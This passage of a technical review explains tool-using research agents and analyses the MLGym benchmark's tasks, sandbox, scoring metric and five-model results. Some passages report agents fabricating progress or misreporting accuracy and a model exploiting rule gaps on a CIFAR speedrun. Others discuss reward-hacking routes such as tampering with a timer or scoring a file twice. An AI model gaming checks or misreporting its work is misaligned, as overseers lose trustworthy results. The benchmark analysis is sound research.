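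On a 300-task subset, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% in one go, 11% when it could act repeatedly through a plain shell, and 18% with the new commands. So a little over half the gain came from acting and seeing results, and the rest came from the interface. Small design choices mattered a lot. A search tool that showed hits one at a time, as a person's text editor does, cut the score from 18% to 12%. This was below the 15.7% scored with no special search tool, because the agent tended to page through every hit until it ran out of money or context.

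An agent's score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together. This also applies to MLGym, for which Nathani and colleagues adapted SWE-agent's interface. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats such interfaces as transitional and argues for redesigning software so that agents can call it directly.

### Training on right answers

ReAct prompting and SWE-agent both left the model's parameters unchanged. Prompting worked for the largest models, but with the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct did worst of the four prompting methods that Yao and colleagues compared. They then fine-tuned these smaller models on 3,000 ReAct runs that ended in the right answer. With fine-tuning, ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of them. The training examples were whole trajectories,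 so they included calls that depended on earlier results, which Toolformer's examples lacked.

Another of Toolformer's gaps was that each new tool needed its own examples and more training. In *TOOLVERIFIER*, Mekala, Weston and colleagues (2024), including three of Toolformer's developers, trained Llama 2 70B to choose a tool from a written description. The training set had only 555 examples and 173 made-up tools. They then tested the model on 17 real tools that were not in its training set. With a few examples of the chosen tool and a step in which it questioned its own choices, the model produced a correct call 89.5% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the best prompting method without the special training.

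Deciding when *not* to call a tool has been harder to teach. In a self-training study by Luo and colleagues, a model was given descriptions of its tools but no examples of their use, and was trained on its own correct answers. When the team kept only answers that had used a tool, the model began calling tools much more often and became less accurate. On trivia questions, its calling rate rose from 14.5% to 67% and its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.9%. On school arithmetic, the rate rose from 7% to 75% and accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. Adding correct answers that had used no tool to the training data brought accuracy back to about where it started.

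In the study, the model trained on that mixed training set gained 3.7 points on obscure subjects. Offering the model the tools in its prompt without that training had already gained 1.5 points, so the training itself added only about two.

Other teams have run into the same problem. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model whose tool training consisted almost entirely of examples with a tool call. After this training, the model called a tool on 70 of 72 prompts that needed none. Including examples of direct answers doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues did so in a 6,000-example training set for a small Qwen model, and its average number of calls per task still rose from 0.94 to almost exactly one.

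*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on the outcomes of its own attempts instead of on examples to copy. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the text of better-than-expected attempts more likely and the text of worse ones less likely. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used this method to train a model to solve competition mathematics problems with a tool that runs Python code. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, with no separate reward for the code.

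For each token in an attempt, the training rule maximises

min(*r* · *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*).

Here *r* is the token's new probability divided by its old one, *A* is an estimate of how much better the attempt went than expected, and "clip" keeps *r* within the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the rule stops raising the probability of a token from a good attempt once it has risen by 20%. This keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. Feng and colleagues applied the rule only to text the model had written, because the model doesn't need to learn to predict Python's output.

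They tested several versions of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.7% | – |
| Demonstrations of using code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

Each year's competition has 30 problems, so using code helped the model solve about eight more problems in 2024 and four more in 2025. Feng and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, so chance variation between attempts explains little of the gain, but 30 problems is still a small sample. The model also learned to read an error message, fix its code and run it again, although no demonstration had targeted this. Running experiments requires the same sort of correction.

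Toolformer's filter compared the text with and without one particular call, which showed whether that call had helped. ReTool's reward covers the entire attempt, so a useless call in a correct solution gets the same credit as the call that solved the problem. But the reward can be used to score a long chain of calls with no existing text to predict, as long as someone has the right answer.

Nor did the reward teach restraint. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey, describe ReTool's reward as discouraging unnecessary calls, but the formula contains no such penalty, and by the end of training the model wrote code for nearly 98% of questions. Toolformer ignored the cost of a call, and so did ReTool. Agents that run experiments mostly get a crude substitute from their scaffolds, in the form of a limit on steps or money. (SWE-agent's was $4 per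 problem.)

Rewarding the code as well as the answer can help or hurt. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), a small reward for code that ran raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's peak accuracy from 37.9% to 43.1%. A much stronger penalty for failed code made results worse, perhaps because the model stopped experimenting.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* reports that reinforcement learning raised pass@k at every *k* tested, with the largest gains at small *k*. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that models without the training matched or overtook the trained ones when given enough attempts,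 but that access to code widened the range of problems a model could solve. If models without the training generally catch up in this way, training agents by trial and error will make them better at applying known methods long before it helps them find new ones.

Toolformer's method of having a model annotate existing text has largely gone out of use. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how later training sets grew through synthetic tools, tasks and dialogues instead. For a current example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that combined example runs with reinforcement learning on tasks that used 1,107 different tools, with about 62 available in a typical task. Beam's developers checked the model's work against either a rubric, a set of rules or the expected final state of the environment.

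*RLP* and *REER-PT* (2026) apply Toolformer's prediction test to reasoning instead of tool calls. *REER-PT* applies it to short explanatory notes inserted into training text.

### MLAgentBench: agents that run experiments

Competition problems have known answers and research problems don't, but an experiment can still produce a score. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, built an early test on this basis. They gave agents a task description, data and usually a starting program, and let them read and edit files, run Python and look at the output. The final version, *MLAgentBench* (2024), has 13 tasks:

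- three use standard datasets, including CIFAR-10;
- two are beginners' contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions;
- four are Kaggle contests that were between two and ten months old when the team chose them;
- two are open research problems, one of which, BabyLM, is to train a language model on only 10 million words;
- two ask for faster code instead of better predictions.

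(The first version had two more, which asked for tools to help with literature reviews and references. No run completed either.)

The agent follows ReAct's cycle, but before each action it must also update a research plan and check whether its claims rest on results it has actually seen. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 could take up to 30 actions per run and Claude 1 up to 50.

A run succeeds if its final result is more than 10% better than the starting program's. That is a low bar. The starting program for CIFAR-10 gets about 52%, so an agent needs about 57% if the 10% is relative, or 62% if it means percentage points. Both are far below the scores of published networks. Four tasks had no working starting program, so the baseline was random guessing. On one of these, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, guessing scores 50%.

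Even so, success rates varied widely. In 2023 the GPT-4 agent succeeded in almost 90% of runs on a standard dataset, where the task was to sort a network of scientific papers by subject. It succeeded in 0% to 30% of runs on the recent Kaggle contests and 0% on BabyLM. The agent had only eight runs per task, and one with a true success rate of 30% would fail all eight about 6% of the time, so a single zero is weak evidence. But the overall pattern was the same in the final version. The best of seven models, Claude 3 Opus, averaged 37.5%, and success rates ranged from 100% on older datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle contests.

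One explanation is contamination, since the models had probably read many solutions to the older tasks and few or none to the newer ones. But the newer tasks were also harder and less tidy, and MLAgentBench can't separate the two causes.

The logs are more informative than the averages. On CIFAR-10, Claude 1 got stuck debugging its own changes in 40% of runs. In another 20% it made up progress, for instance by announcing an improvement without running the new program. One agent reported that its 26.35% accuracy "improves over baseline by 10%" even though the baseline of 51.80% was listed just above. GPT-4 mostly avoided these errors and more often failed because of bad plans, which it usually made in the first few steps and which were hard to recover from.

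Unlike Toolformer, these agents could act repeatedly, so a missed tool call did not have to ruin the steps that followed. After a crash, an agent could read the error and try again, and it could undo a change that lowered the score.

MLAgentBench scores only the final number, so it doesn't measure whether an agent's idea was good. An improvement from tuning earns the same credit as one from a new method, and a good idea that is still full of bugs after 50 actions earns nothing. Agents can also misread the number. On a task about predicting the progress of Parkinson's disease, one agent tried to *increase* its prediction error because the instructions had not said that lower was better.

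Much stronger models still have this problem. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, researchers asked current models to beat the human speed record for training a network on CIFAR-10. Anthropic's Fable cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds with a new way of shrinking the images, a real improvement on a heavily optimized program. It also exploited gaps in the rules, sometimes knowingly, and the researchers had to regrade much of its work by hand to find out which part of the speedup was real.

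## MLGym: the environment and its 13 tasks

The tasks in MLGym, which Nathani and colleagues released in February 2025, look much like those in MLAgentBench. The main difference is that they built MLGym on a standard reinforcement learning interface so that other teams could use the tasks to train agents as well as test them.

### The Gym interface

Gym is a software library that OpenAI released in 2016 to connect learning programs to the environments they act in. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes its maintained successor. Anyone who writes an environment has to provide two main functions. `reset` puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation. `step` carries out one action and returns the next observation and a *reward*, a number that is higher when things go better. They also declare which actions and observations are possible.

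Mountain Car is a classic environment in which a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill. Each observation gives the car's position and speed, and each action pushes the car left or right. In MLGym's version, the learning program receives a large reward for reaching the top and a small penalty for each push. It has to discover that backing up the opposite slope first gives the car enough speed, which Towers and colleagues note is often difficult without a deliberate exploration method. The same learning program can also run on a maze or an arcade game, because `reset` and `step` aren't specific to cars.

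MLGym's environment is a computer terminal. An action is a shell command, an observation is the terminal's output, and `reset` sets up a fresh workspace. On the project's web page (*The MLGym Framework*), Nathani, Madaan and colleagues call it the first framework with a Gym interface for research agents. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* now offers the same `reset` and `step` functions for training agents on coding, web browsing and games.

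It is less obvious what the reward should be, since opening a file neither raises nor lowers a score. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.libs.mlgym*, which connects MLGym to a library for reinforcement learning, has a simple answer. Most commands earn nothing. When a command prints a score, the agent earns that score minus the baseline's. This works for a game where more points are better, but on a task where lower is better, the same subtraction would reward getting worse. An agent could also collect the reward again by scoring the same file twice. A team that trains agents this way would need to fix both problems first. (Others have used MLGym only as the final test, as *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling* did for agents trained on generated tasks.)

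Towers and colleagues also distinguish two ways for an attempt to end: *termination*, when the task is over, and *truncation*, when time runs out. In their example of a car race, if the race ends after the last lap, the best driver may cross the line at a speed that would cause a crash just beyond it, but if time simply runs out there, the driver should keep the car under control. MLGym's limit of 50 steps looks like truncation, but it works like termination for the agent because MLGym then scores whatever code the agent has left. An agent at step 49 should therefore make sure that its best version is in place, even if it has a promising experiment half written.

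### Agent, environment, datasets and tasks

MLGym's software has four separate parts, which other teams can replace or extend one at a time.

MLGym's agent component wraps a language model in code, called a scaffold, that manages the model's history and spending. A team can compare models fairly by swapping only the model, or it can keep the model and swap the scaffold.

MLGym's environment component runs the agent's commands inside a Docker container, an isolated system with its own files and programs. It installs the software a task needs and copies in the data and code. The agent runs without administrator rights so that the environment can control which files it may change.

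MLGym defines datasets separately from tasks, so several tasks can share one dataset, and a single task can score a method on several datasets to test whether it generalizes. A task definition adds a scoring script, a time limit and, usually, starter code. Leaving out the starter code or putting bugs in it creates a harder version of the task.

The scoring scripts and any locally stored data are read-only, and an agent that tries to edit a scoring script gets a message saying it can't. This blocks the crudest kind of reward hacking, but the agent can still read the script and see exactly what it checks. Read-only files also don't keep test answers secret on a public dataset like CIFAR-10, whose test labels anyone can download. For data hosted on Hugging Face, the agent gets only an address and an instruction to use the data there. Nathani and colleagues expect that using different data would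 break the scoring or lower the agent's score. That is probably true of unrelated data, but extra images from the same categories as CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks, could well raise a score on that task.

The agent can use ordinary shell commands and SWE-agent's commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The file viewer shows 1,000 lines at a time instead of SWE-agent's 100. The agent can also call `validate` to get a score and keep working, or `submit` to run the same scoring script and end the run.

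Nathani and colleagues also built tools that would have made the agent's work more like a researcher's. One searches the Semantic Scholar database for papers, and another downloads a PDF and turns it into text. A memory tool saves notes on experiments and returns the two most similar to a query. The agents in the reported comparison had none of these tools, only SWE-agent's tools and the scoring commands. The developers describe memory as helpful on long tasks and show runs in which an agent looked up its best settings and continued from there. Those runs show that the tool works, but without matched runs for comparison, it is hard to know how much it would have changed the scores.

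### The tasks

| Group | Task | Measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | House prices | R², the share of price variation explained | 0.88 |
| Images | CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 49.7% |
| Images | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | accuracy | 78.3% |
| Images | MS-COCO (captions) | BLEU, overlap with human captions | 0.279 |
| Language | MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | accuracy | 52.5% |
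| Language | Language modelling | loss on unseen text (lower is better) | 4.673 |
| Reinforcement learning | Mountain Car | average reward | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | MetaMaze | average return | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Breakout | average score | 48.8 |
| Games | Prisoner's Dilemma | average reward | 2.372 |
| Games | Battle of the Sexes | average reward | 1.023 |
| Games | Colonel Blotto | average reward | −0.248 |
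| Logic | 3-SAT | seconds to solve 100 problems (lower is better) | 16.158 |

In most of the data-science, image and language tasks, as in CIFAR-10, the agent gets a simple program to improve. The house-price program is a linear model with hardly any data preparation. On MNLI, the agent starts from BERT, a language model from 2018, and has to fine-tune it better than the supplied program does. The baseline of 52.5% leaves a lot of room for improvement, since BERT's developers reported about 84% when they released it.

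The language-modelling task gives the agent the hardest starting program to improve. The program comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so skilled people had already tuned it. The agent has two graphics processors, 1.77 billion training tokens and 40 minutes per training command. MLGym uses the contest's eighth version, though contestants had published faster ones by the time MLGym came out.

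In the reinforcement-learning tasks, the language model edits a program that trains a small neural network to drive the car, find its way through the maze or play Breakout. The supplied programs use PPO, a standard algorithm with the clipped update rule described above for ReTool, but the agent can switch to a different algorithm.

The game tasks involve less strategy than their names suggest, because the agent may read the opponent's code and the opponent never changes. The agent therefore doesn't have to guess what the opponent will do, as players normally would. Nathani and colleagues say the games test whether a model can understand code and exploit it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to go to the same place but prefer different ones. Both games last 20 rounds. In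 Colonel Blotto, each player divides troops among several battlefields without seeing the other's choice, and the larger force wins each field.

In the two 20-round games, the opponent looks back only one round. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a player faces at most 80 different situations across the 20 rounds. A short program could work backwards from the last round to find the best move in each situation. An agent can therefore calculate the highest possible average score, which leaves it nothing more to discover. Nathani and colleagues plan later versions with hidden opponents and a tournament, which would test strategy much better.

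### The 3-SAT task

3-SAT is a kind of logic puzzle. Every variable is either true or false, each clause mentions three variables, and the aim is to make all the clauses true at once. A tiny example is:

(not *a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or not *b* or *c*) and (*a* or not *c* or *d*)

MLGym supplies a solver that uses DPLL, a method from the early 1960s. The solver picks a variable, guesses its value, works out what follows, and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. Suppose it guesses that *a* is true. This satisfies the last clause and leaves (*b* or *c*) and (not *b* or *c*). If it then guesses that *c* is false, *b* would have to be both true and false to satisfy the two clauses, so the solver has to go back. Starting with *c* as true would have satisfied both clauses and avoided the contradiction.

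A bad choice adds almost no work in a puzzle this small, but a single bad choice near the start of a large one can lead to thousands of dead ends. The agent has to write the function that chooses the next variable, since the supplied version chooses at random. The agent can read the rest of the solver but not change it.

The score is the total time for 100 generated puzzles, so the function has to run quickly as well as reduce the number of guesses. A function that halves the number of guesses but triples the time each one takes is worse than choosing at random. The trade-off is realistic, and the agent can explore it quickly because the task needs no graphics processor and an entire run takes about half an hour.

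But the task doesn't require a new idea. Textbooks describe good rules for choosing a variable, such as preferring variables that appear often in short clauses, and a language model's training data probably includes them. Timing is also noisy because the same function takes slightly longer when the computer is busy. An agent that tests small variations will therefore sometimes measure an improvement that isn't real.

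### One run, from first command to submission

This run on CIFAR-10 is invented, but its limits are MLGym's real ones. The instructions describe the agent's tools, tell it to aim for the best possible score instead of submitting its first working solution, and suggest that it build its own validation sets. They end with the state of the terminal, which shows that no file is open and 50 steps remain.

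The agent replies with a short discussion and exactly one command. It first lists the files with `ls -a`, then opens the baseline program. At step 3 it runs the program, which takes about 15 minutes and writes its predictions for the test images to `submission.csv`. At step 4 it runs `validate`, which returns a score of 49.7%.

At step 5 the agent tries to replace the network with a larger one but gets the indentation wrong. The editor rejects the change and shows the error, and the attempt still counts as a step. The agent corrects the edit at step 6 and starts training at step 7. After 30 minutes the environment stops the program before it has written any predictions, so the agent learns only that the network was too slow. The agent makes the network smaller at step 8 and trains again at step 9, and at step 10 `validate` returns 71%.

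An experiment therefore takes at least three steps, one each to edit, train and score, so the agent can run about 16 experiments in 50 steps if nothing goes wrong. The baseline already uses 15 of the 30 minutes allowed, so the agent can at most double the training time. Any further gain has to come from a better network, better settings or faster code.

The agent's history is even more limited, because the scaffold keeps only the five most recent interactions, which is less than two full experiments. By step 16 the 71% result is no longer in the model's input. If the agent's next few changes make the result worse, the input may not show that an earlier version was better, or which settings produced it. The agent can save this information with ordinary commands, for example by copying the good program to `best.py` and writing the score in a text file. The memory tool, which it didn't use,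 would have made this easier.

Suppose the agent reaches 84% accuracy at step 38 and saves a copy, but its later changes lower accuracy to 80%. If it restores the copy, trains again and calls `submit`, it gets about 84%. If it keeps experimenting until step 50, MLGym automatically submits the last version, and the agent gets 80%. Nathani and colleagues record both the best score an agent reached and the score it submitted, so they can distinguish failing to find a good solution from finding one but not submitting it.

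CIFAR-10 runs took about four hours on average. Each model made four runs per task, and a cost limit could end a run before the model had used all its steps.

### What the submission format allows

A Kaggle entry is usually a file of predictions, and so is a submission to the CIFAR-10 task. Nathani and colleagues point out that many research results don't fit into such a file. A game strategy, for example, is a program that responds to what the opponent does. For the reinforcement-learning tasks, the agent submits a set of networks, each trained from a different random starting point fixed in advance. The scoring script averages their results over several versions of the environment, so a single lucky training run can't determine the score.

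Every MLGym task comes with its own scoring script, which can test what a method does instead of checking a list of answers. This is an advantage because an agent can get a perfect file of CIFAR-10 predictions by copying the public labels, whereas Breakout has no such labels to copy.

Submitted code could interfere with the program that grades it, which a file of predictions can't do even if the predictions are faked. The agent's 3-SAT function runs inside the solver while the solver is being timed, so in principle it could tamper with the timer. Making the scoring script read-only protects the file on disk but not necessarily the program while it is running.

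### Why the benchmark stays at Level 1

Nathani and colleagues place the benchmark at Level 1 of their scale, where an agent improves on a given baseline, because its tasks don't allow a fair test of Level 2. Most of the datasets and problems are old and have many good published solutions, so contamination is probably a problem for most of the benchmark, not only for CIFAR-10.

The design also leaves out large parts of research. People have already chosen the question, the data and the measure of success. Without the literature tools, the agent doesn't have to survey earlier work. It also doesn't have to explain its result. If it changes the network, the learning rate and the data preparation together and accuracy rises by ten points, it gets full credit without finding out which change mattered. A researcher would normally run further experiments to isolate the cause.

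Nathani and colleagues suggest in their discussion of risks that a model that solves a substantial part of the benchmark can probably do many open-ended AI research tasks, and that AI companies could use the benchmark to measure their models' autonomy. That goes further than the design supports, because a high score would mainly show that a model can work in an unfamiliar codebase, run experiments within a budget and keep track of its results.

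Other teams can add harder tasks, since a new one needs little more than a configuration file and a scoring script. A task based on a recent enough problem could extend MLGym to Level 2. Level 3 is harder to reach because somebody has to judge whether a method is new and worth publishing, which a scoring script can't do. Nathani and colleagues doubt whether anyone can define scientific novelty precisely enough for an agent to work with.

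## MLGym: how five models scored

Nathani and colleagues tested five leading models of 2024 on MLGym: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores don't describe current models. Every model had the same scaffold, tools and 50-step limit. Each made four runs on each of the 13 tasks, for 260 runs in total.

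For each model and task, Nathani and colleagues report the *best attempt*, which is the best score that any `validate` call returned in the four runs, and the *best submission*, which is the best score among the four final versions. These are some of the best attempts:

| Task | Baseline | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 0.497 | 0.548 | 0.733 | **0.895** | 0.840 | 0.857 |
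| Language modelling, loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | none | 4.361 | 4.476 | 4.166 | **3.966** |
| Captions, BLEU | 0.279 | 0.294 | 0.176 | **0.298** | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Breakout, score | 48.8 | 58.9 | none | 35.0 | **71.4** | 63.5 |
| Mountain Car, reward | 33.8 | 18.7 | −215.8 | 36.3 | 92.5 | **96.3** |
| Colonel Blotto, reward | −0.248 | 0.043 | 0.047 | **0.576** | 0.249 | 0.248 |
| 3-SAT, seconds (lower is better) | 16.16 | 13.79 | 13.68 | 15.73 | 14.36 | **13.65** |

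"None" means that the model produced no valid solution in four runs.

The five models each attempted the same 13 tasks, and a model's best attempt beat the baseline in 56 of the 65 cases. GPT-4o failed to beat it on four tasks, Llama on two and the other three models on one each. Claude and o1-preview each had the top score on five tasks, Gemini on two and Llama on one.

Some of the gains were large. Claude raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.7% to 89.5%. On language modelling, o1-preview cut the trained model's loss from 4.673 to 3.966, equivalent to a drop in perplexity from about 107 to 53.

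On the captioning task, GPT-4o, Gemini and o1-preview never beat the program they started with, which would have scored 0.279 if submitted unchanged. On Mountain Car, GPT-4o's best controller scored −215.8, while a car that never moved would have incurred no penalties and scored about zero.

### Finding a good solution and submitting it

Claude's best captioning attempt scored 0.298 on `validate`, the highest of any model, but the best final submission from its four runs scored 0.125. On Colonel Blotto, its best attempt scored 0.576 and its best submission 0.228. Gemini's best attempt on CIFAR-10 scored 84.0% and its best submission 75.8%.

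The best submission was worse than the best attempt in 26 of the 63 pairings with a valid score. Most of these gaps are tiny, and some of those on the games may be due to chance, because the opponents choose partly at random and the same strategy can score slightly differently each time. The large gaps more likely arose because the agents failed to go back to an earlier version. The scaffold showed the model only its last five interactions, and the agents in this comparison did not have MLGym's memory tool.

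### From raw scores to AUP

Nathani and colleagues combine each model's results into one number, the *area under the performance profile* (AUP), because accuracies, losses and times in seconds can't be averaged directly.

The calculation starts with the *performance ratio*, *r*, which compares a model with the best model on the same task. It is the best model's score divided by this model's score, or the fraction is inverted if lower scores are better. The best model has *r* = 1, and a larger ratio is worse. On CIFAR-10, o1-preview's ratio is 0.895 / 0.857 = 1.044.

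A model that produces no valid solution, or doesn't beat the baseline, gets the baseline's ratio times 1.05. On Breakout, Claude scored 35.0, below the baseline of 48.8, so its ratio is (71.4 / 48.8) × 1.05 = 1.54.

The *performance profile* of a model is a curve, ρ(τ), that gives the share of tasks on which log₁₀ *r* is at most τ. At τ = 0, this is the share on which the model was the best. At τ = 0.1, it is the share on which the model was within about 26% of the best, since 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26. Claude's profile starts at 5/13, reaches 11/13 by τ = 0.1 and gets to 1 at τ = 0.42. A curve that rises early has more area under it, so a higher AUP is better.

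The area has a much simpler form. Each task adds a step to the curve, from 0 up to 1/13, at the point where τ equals that task's log₁₀ *r*. If the calculation runs from 0 to some endpoint *T*, the step encloses an area of (*T* − log₁₀ *r*)/13. Adding up the 13 steps gives

AUP = ∫₀ᵀ ρ(τ) dτ = *T* − (average of log₁₀ *r* over the tasks).

AUP is therefore a constant minus the average log ratio. Claude's log ratio is 0 on the five tasks where it was best and totals 0.02 on four others where it was close to the best. It is 0.053 on language modelling, 0.061 on 3-SAT, 0.186 on Breakout and 0.424 on Mountain Car. The sum is 0.744, which gives an average of 0.057 over the 13 tasks.

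The same calculation for all five models, from the published best attempts, shows what the constant was:

| Model | Average log ratio | Published AUP | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.049 | 1.150 | 1.199 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.057 | 1.142 | 1.199 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.059 | 1.140 | 1.199 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.184 | 1.015 | 1.199 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 1.000 | 1.198 |

The sums agree to within rounding, so *T* was about 1.2. The published formula starts its integral at 1 instead of 0, an error that doesn't affect the reported scores. On a log₁₀ scale, a threshold of 1 means ten times worse than the best model, and the area between 1 and 1.2 can't exceed 0.2, so the printed formula could not have produced scores above 1. The 1 is probably left over from versions of the method whose threshold is the ratio itself, which can't go below 1.

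Because AUP uses logarithms, a difference between two models' scores can be converted back into a ratio. The average of the logs is the log of the *geometric mean*, which here is the 13th root of the product of 13 numbers. o1-preview leads Claude by 0.008, and 10^0.008 is 1.02, so it did about 2% better per task in the geometric mean. Its lead over GPT-4o is 0.150, which converts to 41%.

Percentages of the AUP don't mean much, because they depend on where the calculation stops. On MLGym's web page, Nathani, Madaan and colleagues recommend Gemini as the best balance of performance and cost, with 99% of o1-preview's AUP. By the same measure GPT-4o, which was 41% behind, has 87%. If the calculation had stopped at *T* = 2 instead of 1.2, GPT-4o would have had 92% with the same results.

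(Gemini may be an even better bargain than they suggest. They put it at about nine times cheaper than o1-preview. But the average token counts and prices in the paper come to roughly $9.20 for o1-preview and $0.36 for Gemini, a factor of 25.)

### How much depends on Colonel Blotto

Ratios make sense for quantities like seconds, where zero means none, but rewards in Colonel Blotto can be negative, so dividing one by another gives odd results. Claude's 0.576 divided by Llama's 0.043 is 13.4, so Claude counts as about 13 times better in the AUP. Adding 1 to every reward would cut that ratio to 1.5 without changing the differences between the models. A model that scored −0.1 would have beaten the baseline of −0.248, but its ratio would be negative and have no logarithm.

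Blotto is only one of 13 tasks, but it accounts for 57% of o1-preview's total log ratio and 42% to 48% of the totals for Gemini, Llama and GPT-4o. It adds nothing to Claude's total, because Claude scored best on it. Without Blotto, o1-preview's lead over Claude grows from 2% to 9%, its lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 41% to 26%, and Gemini moves ahead of Claude into second place. Nathani and colleagues also ranked the models with a Borda count, which awards points by rank, regardless of the size of the gaps. That ranking covers 11 of the tasks and also puts Gemini second.

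Scores below the baseline have the opposite problem, because the 5% rule limits how much they can lower the AUP. On Mountain Car, GPT-4o's −215.8 and Llama's 18.7 both count as 32.2. Gemini's captioning score, less than half the baseline, counts the same as a score 5% below it. So a disastrous score barely lowers the AUP, while a small positive reward in Blotto lowers it sharply.

Even on ordinary tasks, the size of a model's lead depends on the measure used. On language modelling, o1-preview was 10% better than GPT-4o by loss and 48% better by perplexity, which is the same result on a different scale. On CIFAR-10, Claude's lead over o1-preview is 4% by accuracy and 36% by error rate. Nothing about the tasks makes either measure the right one, so the AUP's weighting of the tasks depends partly on an arbitrary choice of what each task reports.

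### AUP values from different studies

Three of the five models have a higher AUP for their best submissions than for their best attempts. For o1-preview, AUP rises from 1.150 to 1.176, even though its raw scores are equal or worse on all 13 tasks. This can happen because AUP measures each model relative to the best score on each task. On Blotto, the best attempt was Claude's, at 0.576, but the best submission was o1-preview's, at 0.247. The ratio of the best score to o1-preview's therefore fell from 2.3 to 1, which is enough to explain the whole rise.

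An AUP therefore measures a model relative to the others in the same table. If a much better model were added, every existing score would fall, but the gaps between the existing models would stay the same as long as *T* did not change. An AUP of 1.15 in one study therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with 0.98 in another.

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) tested small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on MLGym before and after training them on generated research tasks. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model has an average AUP of 0.89 in one comparison and 1.02 in another. Its task scores are practically identical in both, so the two averages appear to come from the same runs, compared with different trained models.

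In the second comparison, the same untrained model's AUP also ranges from 0.63 to 1.58 across three repetitions. The other models rise and fall with it, all scoring above 1.5 in the first repetition and below 0.7 in the second. Four models are unlikely to have all got lucky together. The scale probably moved, because each repetition had its own best scores and perhaps its own endpoint.

One solution is to measure every model against a fixed reference. Lyu and colleagues score their agents against the best human-designed methods for each task. The best human result on a measure is worth 50 points and the theoretical upper limit is worth 100, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

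### How the runs failed

Nathani and colleagues analysed 220 trajectories, four runs by each model on 11 of the 13 tasks. (The two missing tasks are apparently captioning and MNLI, which are also absent from the rankings. That is a pity, because captioning was the task on which the most models failed to beat the baseline.)

MLGym sorts the errors that ended runs into six kinds, such as hitting the cost limit, exceeding the model's context or crashing. Three quarters of these errors were *evaluation errors*, in which the scoring script found no submission or one in the wrong format. Gemini never made an invalid submission, and o1-preview and Claude made fewer than the other two models. For Gemini, o1-preview and Claude, hitting the cost limit was the second most common error, so a larger budget might have raised their scores.

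A run that ended in an error counts as *failed* if it never produced a valid score and *incomplete* if it produced at least one. GPT-4o had the most failed runs. It also took the fewest actions, which suggests that it often crashed or gave up early. Some agents submitted as early as step 5. Claude also had a high failure rate, despite being among the top three. A best-of-four score easily hides such failures, because a model that fails half its runs still has a 94% chance of at least one valid result in four.

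Language modelling and the three reinforcement-learning tasks had the highest failure rates. The reinforcement-learning tasks have the most complicated code, and agents working on them spent more of their steps reading files. Every run on Fashion MNIST and the Prisoner's Dilemma produced a valid submission.

Half of all actions were file edits. Agents typically began with a few shell commands to look around, then alternated between editing, viewing, training and validating. They validated most often on 3-SAT and the games, where an experiment takes minutes at most. Only 1% of actions were searches, all for files or text inside them, since the agents had no tool for searching the literature. Nathani and colleagues suggest that better search strategies might help, though there is little to search for in a task with a handful of files and a viewer that shows 1,000 lines at a time.

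Cai and colleagues found that smaller models fail differently. Before training, their Qwen3 models mostly got stuck in editing loops, making useless changes until they ran out of steps. After training, the loops largely disappeared and the main cause of failure was the format of the submission, as it had been for the five models from 2024. The larger commercial models in their comparison also avoided the loops but often finished below the baseline.

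### Did the models only tune hyperparameters?

The best-known finding from MLGym, stated in the paper's abstract, is that the models usually improved on the baselines "by finding better hyperparameters" and generated no novel hypotheses, algorithms, architectures or substantial improvements.

Nathani and colleagues publish no count to support this finding. They count errors, actions, tokens and costs, but not how many improvements came from hyperparameters, how many from a different network and how many from something else. The action analysis doesn't separate these either, because it classes both changing a learning rate and writing a new kind of layer as edits. The finding seems to rest on the team's reading of the trajectories. That is a reasonable way to form an impression of 260 runs, but another team would have to reread the trajectories to check it.

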